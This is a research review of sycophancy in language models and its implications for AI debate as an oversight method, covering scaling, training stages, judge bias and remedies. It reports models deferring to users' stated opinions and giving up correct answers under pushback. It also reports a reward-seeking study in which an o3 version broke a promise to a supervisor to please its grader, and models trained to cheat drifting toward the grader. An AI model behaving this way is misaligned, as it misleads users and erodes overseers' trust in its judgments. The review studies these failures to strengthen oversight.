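Early measurements suggested that sycophancy would get worse with larger models and further training. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that larger models repeated users' views on politics, philosophy and AI research more often, up to the largest size tested, 52 billion parameters. Preference training with RLHF did not reduce the tendency and sometimes increased it. If judges behave this way, the most capable models would be the easiest to sway with a line such as "I think the second side is wrong". Later evidence gives less reason to worry about size and suggests that preference training is only one of several training stages that matter.

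### What the first experiments found

*Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the same kinds of questions. The user describes themselves and their views, and the model then chooses between two answers to a question on the same subject. The share of answers that matched the user's view rose by 19.8% between the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models, and by another 10.0% at 540 billion (both apparently in percentage points). When the prompt left out the user's views, the models did not particularly favor the matching answers, so the stated views were responsible for the shift.

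Wei and colleagues saw no obvious reason for size to have this effect, but they mention that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user. A small model that can't do this would match the user about half the time by chance, so it would look independent. This difference in ability should matter little for a debate judge, because even a small model can probably identify which side "I think the second side is wrong" favours.

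Supervised fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions had a larger effect than either increase in model size. It made the 8B model match the user's view 26.0% more often, and it raised the rate at every size. This training does not use raters' preferences between replies. The researchers suggest that the training examples may never have taught the models to distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction.

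The fine-tuned models also agreed with users about obvious errors. They nearly always rejected claims such as 1 + 1 = 956446, though the smallest model did so less reliably. But when the user agreed with the claim, all of them tended to agree too. The user in the sample prompt is a professor of mathematics, so authority may have contributed.

OpenAI's base models did not behave like PaLM. The blogger nostalgebraist repeated the questions about AI research with them in 2023. According to Yao and colleagues, the base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only later models with instruction tuning clearly agreed with users.

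### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Wei and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour through training. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim regardless of its truth, so the right answer never depended on the user. They also removed every claim that the model got wrong when it saw no opinion, because a model that doesn't know whether a claim is true can't learn from it that the opinion is irrelevant.

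After 1,000 training steps, the four models matched users' views 4.7 to 10.0% less often on the original opinion questions, although the new data contained no questions of that kind. The 8B model's rate fell by 8.8%, about a third of the increase from instruction tuning. The larger models also rejected the false sums again, whatever the user thought. The 8B model got worse and accepted all of them, perhaps because it had been guessing about the training claims. If so, removing the claims it got wrong would not have left claims it understood.

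The training prompts closely resembled the test prompts, including the user's self-introduction and the "Agree" and "Disagree" options, so the benefit may be smaller on other kinds of prompts. The method also teaches a model that a user's opinion is no evidence of the right answer, which is correct only if users are no more reliable than chance. Contested motions also have no known answers to train on. A developer could instead train a judge to repeat the verdict it gives without seeing the user's opinion, but this would preserve any mistakes in that verdict.

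### Size in later models

In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in a setting closer to a debate. They assigned each model a side on 100 contested questions, such as whether hydroelectricity is a sustainable way to meet the world's energy demand, and told it to maintain that side. After the model's first response, the user wrote "I do not agree with your argument" four times, each time asking for another short response. GPT-4o judged whether each response still supported the assigned side, and neutral responses counted as abandoning it.

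The table gives the average number of responses, out of five, before the released model stopped arguing for its side. The last two columns show how often a model that first argued for its side still did so after one objection.

| Model | Responses before giving way | Kept its side after one objection, base model | Kept its side after one objection, released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.83 | 71.4% | 14.5% |
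| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.65 | 100% | 97.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.90 | 89.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 93.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.85 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 91.7% | 86.3% |

Larger models kept their positions much longer, and so did models trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, kept its position for 4.85 responses, compared with 4.16 for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini kept its position for 4.97 responses, compared with 4.67 for GPT-4o.

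This test also measures how well a model follows instructions. The smallest Qwen model's average is below one, so in at least 17% of conversations it did not support its side in its first response, before the user had objected. When Hong and colleagues told this model to argue as a third person called Andrew, its average rose to 4.02, higher than the 14B model's average with the ordinary prompt.

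Size helped much less when nobody had assigned a side. In another test, users defended a stereotype with personal experience, claims about what others had seen, and supposed evidence. The three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, resisted for an average of 0.72, 1.14 and 1.32 responses. GPT-4o resisted for 1.23, less than the largest Qwen model.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of model size by adding a single line before a multiple-choice question, with no conversation. The line "I think the answer is X" shifted the log-odds by 2 to 4 for Llama 3.1 at both 8B and 70B, and by 1.4 to 2.8 for the Qwen 2.5 base models at every size from 7B to 72B. The base models' initial preference for their own answer did not grow much with size either. Among the released Qwen models, however, the two largest shifted the most.

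Size did change which sources the models followed. The smallest Qwen base model moved 0.5 log-odds further toward the user's opinion than toward a professor's, and the largest moved 0.5 further toward the professor's. Among the released Qwen models, the user's opinion went from having 0.25 more effect than the professor's to having 1.8 less as size increased. When a stranger was described as almost always wrong, the larger released models discounted the stranger's opinion by 3.6 to 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the 7B model. These results come from factual questions, but they suggest that larger models are better at judging whom to follow, even though they don't follow people less.

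The evidence therefore doesn't support the early view that size itself makes a model more sycophantic, or the opposite view that a larger judge will ignore the user. There is little evidence on moral questions. Kim and Flanigan found no link between a model's accuracy and its tendency to follow misleading advice. When users condemned an act and claimed a consensus, the largest of the three GPT-5.4 models moved least toward the users' rating, but the middle-sized one moved further than the smallest.

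### Agreement at each stage of training

Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, amplifies sycophancy. Their table supports this at 7B and 8B, where the tuned models kept their side after one objection far less often than their base models did. At 14B and above, the tuned models either came within 2 points of their base models or kept their side more often. The base models also tended to repeat the same text from the second response onward, so some of their consistency may not reflect a commitment to their side. Because tuned models have usually gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

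*Don't Blame The Preferences* separates the effects of each training stage by testing three open model families, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers published a version after each stage. The table shows how often each version sided with the user on the questions from Perez and colleagues. A model unaffected by the user's stated opinion would do so about 50% of the time.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
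|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three base models sided with users well over half the time, and later training raised the rate to more than 90%. The preference stage accounts for none of the rise in SmolLM3, little of it in OLMo 3 and about a third in Tülu 3. SmolLM3 had reached 96.1% before supervised fine-tuning, in an intermediate stage that trained it on reasoning.

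The researchers ran two other tests at each stage. One measured how often models abandoned correct answers in mathematics and medicine after a rebuttal. The other, taken from *ELEPHANT*, measured how often they validated users, avoided giving direct guidance or accepted users' assumptions. Three tests on three families give nine comparisons of scores before and after preference training. The score rose in four, by 4.2 points on average, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Across all nine, it rose by an average of only 0.3 points. The differences between families matter more than this average, because all three scores rose in OLMo 3 and none did in SmolLM3.

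### How far the results clear preference training

The researchers stress that in all nine comparisons the fine-tuned model had at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. On opinion questions, this ratio makes the two scores look closer than they are, because a model that ignored users would still score 50%. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training. The first score is 92% of the second, but only 83% when both are measured from 50%.

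The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure agreement. In log-odds, supervised fine-tuning and preference training contributed about equally to the rise in Tülu 3's rate of agreement (0.77 and 0.72). These figures are calculated from the overall rate, not by averaging the shifts on individual questions. On philosophy, supervised fine-tuning raised agreement by only 1.3 points, while preference training raised it by 13.2. Preference training is therefore a plausible cause of sycophancy on some of the questions that most resemble moral debates, at least in this model.

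OLMo 3's largest rise, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. In this stage, its agreement with users on political questions rose from 75.2% to 93.0%, even though no rater was rewarding agreement. The equivalent stage added only 1.5 points to Tülu 3's overall rate, so this kind of training doesn't always have such an effect.

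*Don't Blame The Preferences* also looks for sycophancy in the training data. The researchers found a direction in each model's activations that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets in each model family came from supervised fine-tuning, which used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

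This is weak evidence about the cause. The highest-scoring dataset for Tülu 3 consists of maths problems about named people, and it is hard to see how these would teach a model to agree with users. Strengthening the direction also made models answer "Agree" more often when the user's position required "Disagree". In all three families, the replies favoured in preference training scored higher on average than the rejected ones.

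The moral verdicts are also inconclusive. The researchers repeated the *ELEPHANT* test in which a model reads both sides' accounts of a quarrel separately. Tülu 3 cleared both parties in 97.5% of pairs after supervised fine-tuning and in 99.7% at the end of training. Because it cleared nearly everyone, its verdicts are weak evidence of whether it sides with the user. SmolLM3's rate fell from 71.0% to 47.0% during preference training, but the model also gave more answers with no readable verdict, which the researchers counted as not sycophantic.

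The most important objection is that commercial models, which had gone through preference training themselves, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. The new models could have learned to agree with users by imitating them, which would still make preference training an indirect cause. It is unlikely to be the whole cause, however, because Flan-PaLM, the fine-tuned version of PaLM, also agreed with users more after fine-tuning, even though it learned mainly from older academic datasets rather than chatbot replies.

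### Firmer answers and stronger pushes

Training can make a judge change its answer less often while making it more responsive to the user. Yao and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions on factual questions. They measured the gap (the model's initial preference for its own answer) separately from the push (how far a claim reduces that preference). Later training made the typical gap about 2 to 20 times as large, usually with little change in accuracy. The trained models therefore changed their answers less often when a claim appeared before the question, even though the push was at least as large.

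Suppose that in the road-charging debate, a base model gives the second side a probability of 0.70, and the user's objection lowers its log-odds by 1.0. The probability falls to 0.46 and the verdict flips. After training, the model gives the same side 0.95, and the objection lowers the log-odds by 2.0. The probability falls to 0.72, so the verdict doesn't flip. Measured by flip rate, this would be an improvement, although the user moved the model's log-odds twice as far.

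In some families, stated opinions swayed the final models more than the base models. In base models, the opinion of a user or a professor moved the answer by about 1 in log-odds more than a sentence that merely mentioned the opinion. By the final version, this gap had grown to between 2 and 4 in OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, but it had barely changed in the models built on Llama 3.1. The ranking of sources hardly changed. The researchers made ten comparisons, such as a professor against an unreliable stranger, for each of five families on each of four datasets. Base and final models agreed on which source ranked higher in 196 of the 200 cases.

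This may help explain why training raises agreement on opinion questions while reducing flips on factual ones. If a model has little initial preference on a matter of opinion, a stronger push can decide its answer, but the larger gap on a question of fact can keep that push from changing the answer. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has measured the gap and the push at each training stage on moral or political questions.

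When a user objected after the answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most base models kept at least 80% of their correct answers, even loosely held ones. The released models mostly gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and between 6 and 52% of their firmest ones. In Tülu 3, this tendency to give way was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage. Blank and colleagues, by contrast, traced most of the rise in OLMo 3 to preference training.

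Post-training therefore tends to make models defer more to users, but the stage responsible depends on the developer's data and methods. This is compatible with the theory of how RLHF amplifies agreement, which predicts an increase only where the learned reward is higher for replies that agree with the user. Developers cannot assume that a judge is safe because they skipped preference training, or that adding it will make the judge worse.

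### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to satisfy whatever scores its output, which may not be what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in one capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

The researchers trained copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another learned the reverse. If both copies write what the grader prefers, that version follows the grader's preferences over the users'. This works like giving a judge the same debate twice with users on opposite sides. The researchers taught the preferences through training because a capable model might recognise a preference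 stated in the prompt as a test.

On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided more strongly with the grader over users as training went on. The way they weighed users against OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

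In a related experiment, the grader and OpenAI's leadership had opposing preferences about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

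Training that rewards cheating on tests had an even stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. When the grader and users wanted different styles of code, the original model wrote a given style 29 percentage points more often if the grader preferred it than if users did. After the model had learned to cheat, the difference was 83 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the difference rose only from 0 to 7 points.

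This differs from sycophancy toward a user and may even work against it. A model that optimizes for its grader's reward should follow the user only when it predicts that the grader will reward that. Suppose a debate judge is rewarded during training for matching benchmark labels. If the labels usually agree with experts, the judge could learn to treat "most transport economists reject this motion" as a hint about the label and give less weight to the arguments. If the labels came from users' ratings instead, the user's opinion would be the useful hint.

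The same mechanism might explain OLMo 3's jump in agreement during its last stage. A prompt that describes a user and offers two options looks like an exam question, and the model may take the user's view to be the expected answer. This is speculation. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run and mostly short programming tasks, so their results don't show how a judge of moral arguments would behave.

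### How much carries over to judges

No published study seems to compare judges of moral or political debates across training stages or to isolate the effect of model size. Results for judges of other material show no steady trend with size. In Kim and Khashabi's side-by-side test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini accepted the counterargument about equally often, but the smallest version, nano, accepted it far more often. Among the judges that checked AI agents' work, a false expert note hurt Claude Opus 4.7's judgments more than those of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

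Assistants' deference to a claim in the prompt probably carries over to judges, because Yao and colleagues also found it in base models that had never been trained as assistants. It remained when they gave the released models a plain text to complete instead of a chat message. Assistants' tendency to give way to an objection matters only for judges that hear appeals.

The final models' 92 to 94% agreement with users on opinion questions is a poor predictor of how a debate judge would behave. Those prompts contained a user's views and no arguments, so the models had little else to base an answer on. A judge has read a case for each side and may already prefer one side more strongly before it sees the user's opinion. The long resistance of large models in Hong and colleagues' test applies only partly to judges, because those models were defending a side they had been told to defend. It does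 suggest that a large judge may be better at following an instruction to decide only on the arguments.

Researchers could test the effect of training directly, since the versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from each stage are public. Each version would judge the same debates with no stated opinion and with a user favoring each side. They would calculate the probabilities from the model's scores for the two answers, which works even for a base model that cannot hold a conversation. Reporting the gap and the push separately would show whether a stage had made the judge less responsive to the user or only more confident in its verdict.

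## What the shift means for AI debate as oversight

Debate can supervise an AI only if the arguments decide who wins. When Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, they assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so an honest debater should usually win. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *Confirmation bias* that this requires true arguments to have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, and that the judge should ideally start without a leaning and not know which answer the supervised AI favours.

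A judge that follows a stated opinion gives an advantage to the side the opinion names, whether or not that side is right.

### When the user is wrong

Suppose the debate is about a fact that researchers can check, such as whether a road charge reduced traffic in a city. Without the user's opinion, the judge picks the right side 75% of the time, so its log-odds of being right are ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The user's opinion shifts the log-odds by 0.6 toward the side the user favours. If the user is right, the log-odds rise to 1.70 and the judge is right 85% of the time. If the user is wrong, they fall to 0.50 and the judge is right 62% of the time.

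Debate is useful when the user is wrong, since a user who is already right doesn't need it. In those cases the judge has become worse, catching 62 of every 100 user mistakes where it used to catch 75.

The judge's overall accuracy can hide this. The table is for a hypothetical user who is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of those the judge makes without seeing the user's opinion.

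| | Opinion hidden | Opinion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right when the user is right | 75% | 85% |
| Judge right when the user is wrong | 75% | 62% |
| Judge right overall | 75% | 78% |
| Judge and user both wrong | 7.5% | 11.3% |

A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would keep the opinion in the prompt, even though the share of cases in which nobody notices the mistake has risen by half. Including the opinion lowers overall accuracy only if the user is right less than about 57% of the time.

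The judge in this example defers to the user less than Bayes' rule warrants. An independent user who is right 70% of the time warrants a shift of 0.85, but the judge shifted by 0.6. So even if opinions are evidence, that does not settle whether a debate judge should see them.

### Counting one opinion twice

The user may also misread the verdict. A user who thinks the charge failed will probably feel more confident if the judge agrees. That is reasonable if the judge reached its verdict independently, but if it had read the user's opinion, the verdict partly reflects that opinion.

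Here is the same user, who is right 70% of the time, with judges that differ only in how far the opinion shifts them:

| Shift in log-odds | Judge agrees with the user | User right when the judge agrees | User right when the judge disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 88% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 71% | 84% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 76% | 26% |

Yao and colleagues measured shifts of 2 to 4 in Llama 3.1 on factual questions, so the last row is realistic for some models. The judge in that row agrees with the user nearly nine times out of ten, and its agreement should raise the user's confidence only from 70% to 76%. A user who thought the verdict was independent would raise it to 88%. Disagreement from such a judge is rare, but it should worry the user more than disagreement from an independent judge, because the judge reached it despite the user's opinion.

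Double counting can happen even when the judge weighs the user's opinion correctly. Suppose the judge would give the user's side a probability of 0.75 on the arguments alone. It adds the opinion of a user who is right 70% of the time and reports 0.875. If the user thinks this figure reflects only the arguments and adds their opinion again, they arrive at 0.94.

Warning users about sycophancy helps only partly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule over many exchanges with a sycophantic chatbot. Such a user can become confident of something false, and knowing about the sycophancy makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Because the result is mathematical, it gives no rate for debate judges. It is consistent with the table, since users can correct for the judge's agreement only if they know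 how large the shift is, and few could know that.

The same mistake can enter training. If a developer rewards a model based on both users' ratings and a judge's verdicts, and the judge saw the users' opinions, the verdicts partly repeat the ratings.

### How well judges decide debates

Early results for debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters had the full text, and a tool marked which of their quotations were genuine.

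| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Oversight by debate depends on this pattern. But much of the gain may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge information from the story. In debates about road charging, and about most other policies, the judge already has most of the information the debaters have and must work out what follows from it.

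*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, tested judges that could see the whole problem. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming task or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The weaker judge then marked the solution as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

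Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference. The researchers explain the split by arguing that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of taking it on trust.

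In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in 78 to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In the other two, judges checked less when a critic took part. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 67 to 82% under consultancy to 16 to 31% in debate. These judges seem to have relied on the critic's stated disagreement instead of checking for themselves, much as judges of AI agents relied on the false expert note in tests by Brown and colleagues.

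The two conditions failed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. In the successful pairings, the judges scored within 3 points of the critics, and a judge that just copied a good critic would have done about as well. Copying would be dangerous if the critic were dishonest, but these critics were free to say what they thought. The tasks also had answers that a program could check, whereas a judge can verify much less in a moral argument.

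The most recent results are less favourable to model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is only somewhat better than chance. It did not improve with a single consultant. Initial accuracy was low because, by design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

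Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and that of the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

In the same study, the researchers also tested something closer to a stated opinion by writing a general belief about the topic, true or false, into the judge's instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the right answer in 13.1% of cases before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true belief, it went from 91.4% to 93.4%. The debate hardly moved it from the view in its prompt. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved after the debate, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate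 gave strong reasons to change, so it may have been playing a role. A stated opinion such as "I think the second side is wrong" contains no such instruction and would probably have a weaker effect.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result on contested claims. People with mainstream or sceptical views judged 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). When a consultant argued against judges who had started out right, only 49% of them stayed right.

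GPT-4o also judged debates when prompted with the personas of the study's human participants, including their views on vaccines and masks. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona, so including a view in the prompt does not always make verdicts less accurate. The result probably differs from the October study's because the false belief in that study implied the false answer, while a general distrust of masks has little bearing on whether a cloth mask filters less than a surgical one.

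Human judges are biased too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical techniques such as padding and jargon shifted people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side using them.

### Debaters who know the judge's views

A user's opinion can affect a debate before the judge reads it, by changing which side a model chooses to defend. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested four models on 145 moral and opinion questions where their views were steady. The researchers told each model that the judge had a character suited to the opposite view, then let it choose a side. For instance, a model that had put duty above revenge would be told that the judge was vindictive. All four models abandoned their own view far more often than when they knew nothing about the judge.

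The real judge had no such character and was told to be objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether switching helped the models persuade. It may not have, since the same models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The questions had no correct answers, so the researchers also could not measure the judge's accuracy.

Even so, the finding is a problem for debates in which the AIs choose their sides. If both know that the user opposes road charging, both may choose to argue against it, leaving neither to argue for it. A debater's choice of side also stops being useful evidence, since a debater that picks a side only because the user holds it is repeating the user's opinion.

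Training could make this worse. Suppose a developer rewards debaters for winning before the judge in the earlier example. A debater defending a falsehood wins 25% of the time if the user's opinion is hidden, and 38% if the judge sees that the user believes the falsehood. The truth still wins more often, so a debater that can choose its side will defend the truth. But judges most need honest debaters on harder questions. If the judge would pick the truth only 60% of the time on such a question, the same shift of 0.6 lowers this to 45%, and the debater gets more reward by defending the falsehood the user believes.

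Assigning the sides guarantees that each debater has an opponent, but debaters can still tailor their arguments to the judge's views. Such tailoring did little harm to accuracy in the COVID-19 debates, where persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their views and 77.3% when they did not. Both debaters had the same information, so any advantage from tailoring may have cancelled out.

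### Hiding the opinion

The simplest remedy is to remove the user's view from the judge's prompt, because a judge can't follow an opinion it isn't shown. Developers should also remove it from the debaters' prompts. They can train the judge on synthetic data to disregard opinions, tell it to judge independently, or show it both sides together, but a judge that is still shown the user's opinion could follow it.

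The user can hide an opinion from the judge and add it back after the verdict, which answers the usual objection that hiding it throws away information. Adding the log-odds for the user's reliability to those of the blind verdict gives the same result as a judge that weighed the opinion correctly. The user can then see how much of the result came from the arguments and how much from the opinion, and won't count the opinion twice.

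Some experimental evidence supports hiding names and roles. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied models that exchange answers and revise them. The models deferred too much to their peers much more often than they held too firmly to their own answers, and removing the labels showing whose answer was whose reduced both tendencies. The study had no separate judge, however, and a judge reading two debaters has no answer of its own to defend.

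The main drawback of removing every name is that it can remove good evidence, such as a transport economist's view on traffic or the fact that a toll company paid for the research. It is probably better to let debaters raise these points as arguments, with the data behind them, so that their opponents can reply. Debaters could still write "most economists agree with me", and a filter that removed every sentence of this kind would also remove honest summaries of research.

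### Attributing each view in turn

Sometimes a developer can't remove the opinion, for example because the whole debate refers to it. The developer can then have the judge decide the case twice, once with the user favouring each side, and average the log-odds. In the running example, the judge's log-odds for the correct side are 1.70 in one run and 0.50 in the other. The average is 1.10, which corresponds to the blind verdict of 75%.

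Averaging cancels the influence of the two opinions only if their effects are equal and opposite. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues found that strong condemnation moved moral ratings much further than strong approval. If an opinion in favour of the right side adds 0.2 to the judge's log-odds and one against it subtracts 1.0, the average falls from 1.10 (75%) to 0.70 (67%), so a bias toward condemnation remains.

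No published study seems to have tested this on debates. Khan and colleagues did something similar with the order of speeches, judging every debate twice with the debaters swapped, because model judges favoured certain positions in the order. Opinion is harder to swap than order, because it requires putting a false statement about the user into the prompt and changing any passage in which a debater answers the user.

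Swapping may be more useful for flagging verdicts that depend on the stated opinion. With a shift of 0.6 in each direction, the two runs produce different winners whenever the blind probability is between 0.35 and 0.65. The developer can send those cases to a person. This method doubles the number of runs, and it leaves more cases undecided when more motions are close.

It also detects a judge that has learned to lean against the user. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that most measures of sycophancy score how far a model gives way to the user, with zero as the best result. They can show that a model gives way less, but not that it has started to lean the other way. A judge trained hard to resist users could therefore get an excellent score while penalising whichever side the user supports.

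### Turning assertions into questions

Another remedy is to rewrite the user's statement as a question before the model answers, so that "Road charging is unfair to night-shift workers" becomes "Is road charging unfair to night-shift workers?" In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found that models were more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. The effect grew with the certainty the user expressed, and it was stronger when the user wrote in the first person. Converting statements into questions reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers* gives the reduction as 24% across 440 prompt variations.

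These were chatbots replying to users, whereas a debate judge already has to decide which side has the better case. Changing "I think the second side is wrong" to "Is the second side wrong?" therefore achieves nothing more than deleting the line would. It may even do some harm by naming one side, since Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning an answer moves a model toward it.

Rewriting makes more sense earlier, when the user's message is the only source of the motion. Someone has to turn the complaint about night-shift workers into a question that two debaters can argue, and wording it neutrally keeps the user's opinion out of everything that follows. A model will usually do the rewriting, and it can drop relevant information along with the opinion. If the user wrote that the charge is unfair because the last bus leaves at eleven, the debate should include the fact about the bus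 but not the user's conclusion that the charge is unfair.

### Panels of judges

Asking several judges and taking a vote helps if they make different mistakes. The standard correction for shared mistakes is

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth about 3.5, and that this holds even when all ten agree. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompts did not remove the shared errors.

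A panel of models may not be more accurate than its best member. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of several models did not reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any of the seven sets of material.

None of those panels had read a user's opinion, which would sway every member equally and in the same direction. If three judges are each right 75% of the time without seeing the opinion, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If all three see the opinion from the earlier example, the majority is right 94% of the time when the user is right. When the user is wrong, it is right 68% of the time, which is less accurate than a single judge who hasn't seen the opinion.

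Discussion can make judges more likely to change their verdicts when told what most people prefer. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models compared two answers with and without a claim that most people preferred one of them. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict both times in 74.6% of cases when it judged alone and in 66.7% after one round of discussion with a critic. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies the bias. But discussion also made GPT-4o mini's verdicts less stable when the researchers only swapped the order of the answers, so it may simply make verdicts more changeable. A final judge that read several independent judgments and wrote its own was more resistant to the majority claim.

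The October 2026 study shows conformity more clearly. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a judge in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 53.8% of the time, and the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Minority judges who were right gave in more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%).

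The pattern reversed when the panel had different models on it, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the gain may not come from the mix of models. For human judges, a vote weighted by confidence after the debate worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No kind of panel significantly improved the accuracy of the model judges overall, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

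If a developer uses a panel, its members should be different models that vote separately and have not seen the user's opinion. Each extra judge adds the cost of another full reading of the debate, and the evidence so far suggests that hiding the opinion from one good judge is a better use of the money.

### When the user's values should count

All of these remedies try to keep the user's opinion from affecting the verdict, which can look like a mistake on a question of value. Suppose the debate is meant to help a user decide how to vote on road charging, and this user cares more about low-paid workers than about cleaner air. A judge that ignores those values doesn't answer the user's question. And if there are no moral facts for the judge to find, it is hard to say what a verdict free of anyone's values would be.

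The objection is right that the user's values should count, but the user can state them as criteria instead of as a preferred verdict. The user could write, "Give the effect on low-paid workers twice the weight of the effect on air quality." Both debaters can then argue about how this applies. The debater defending the charge might show that most low-paid workers in the city travel by bus, and that the buses would run faster with fewer cars. The judge may then find for the charge, which the user didn't expect but which fits the user's values. If the user had instead written "I think the charge is wrong", that would have pushed the judge away from this verdict without giving either debater anything to answer.

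A developer can check whether the separation has worked by keeping the criteria fixed and swapping the preferred verdict. If the winner changes, the judge is following the preference. Changing the criteria, however, should change some verdicts.

One difficulty with user-written criteria is that a user can settle the debate in advance, for example by writing "no new costs for drivers". Another is that people don't always know their values until they see a case. Someone may dislike the result of a debate because they have realized that privacy matters to them, and the cameras that enforce the charge record every journey. They should then be able to add privacy to the criteria and run the debate again, but a user who keeps revising until the side they favor wins is letting their prior opinion decide the result.

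Developers also have to choose whose values the judge should use. One person's criteria are appropriate for deciding that person's vote, but no single user's criteria have the authority to settle verdicts that train a model for millions of people. The developer could have the judge decide each debate under several sets of criteria and report where the verdicts differ. This would cost more and give a less tidy reward signal, but a disagreement about values would not be mistaken for a finding about which side argued better.
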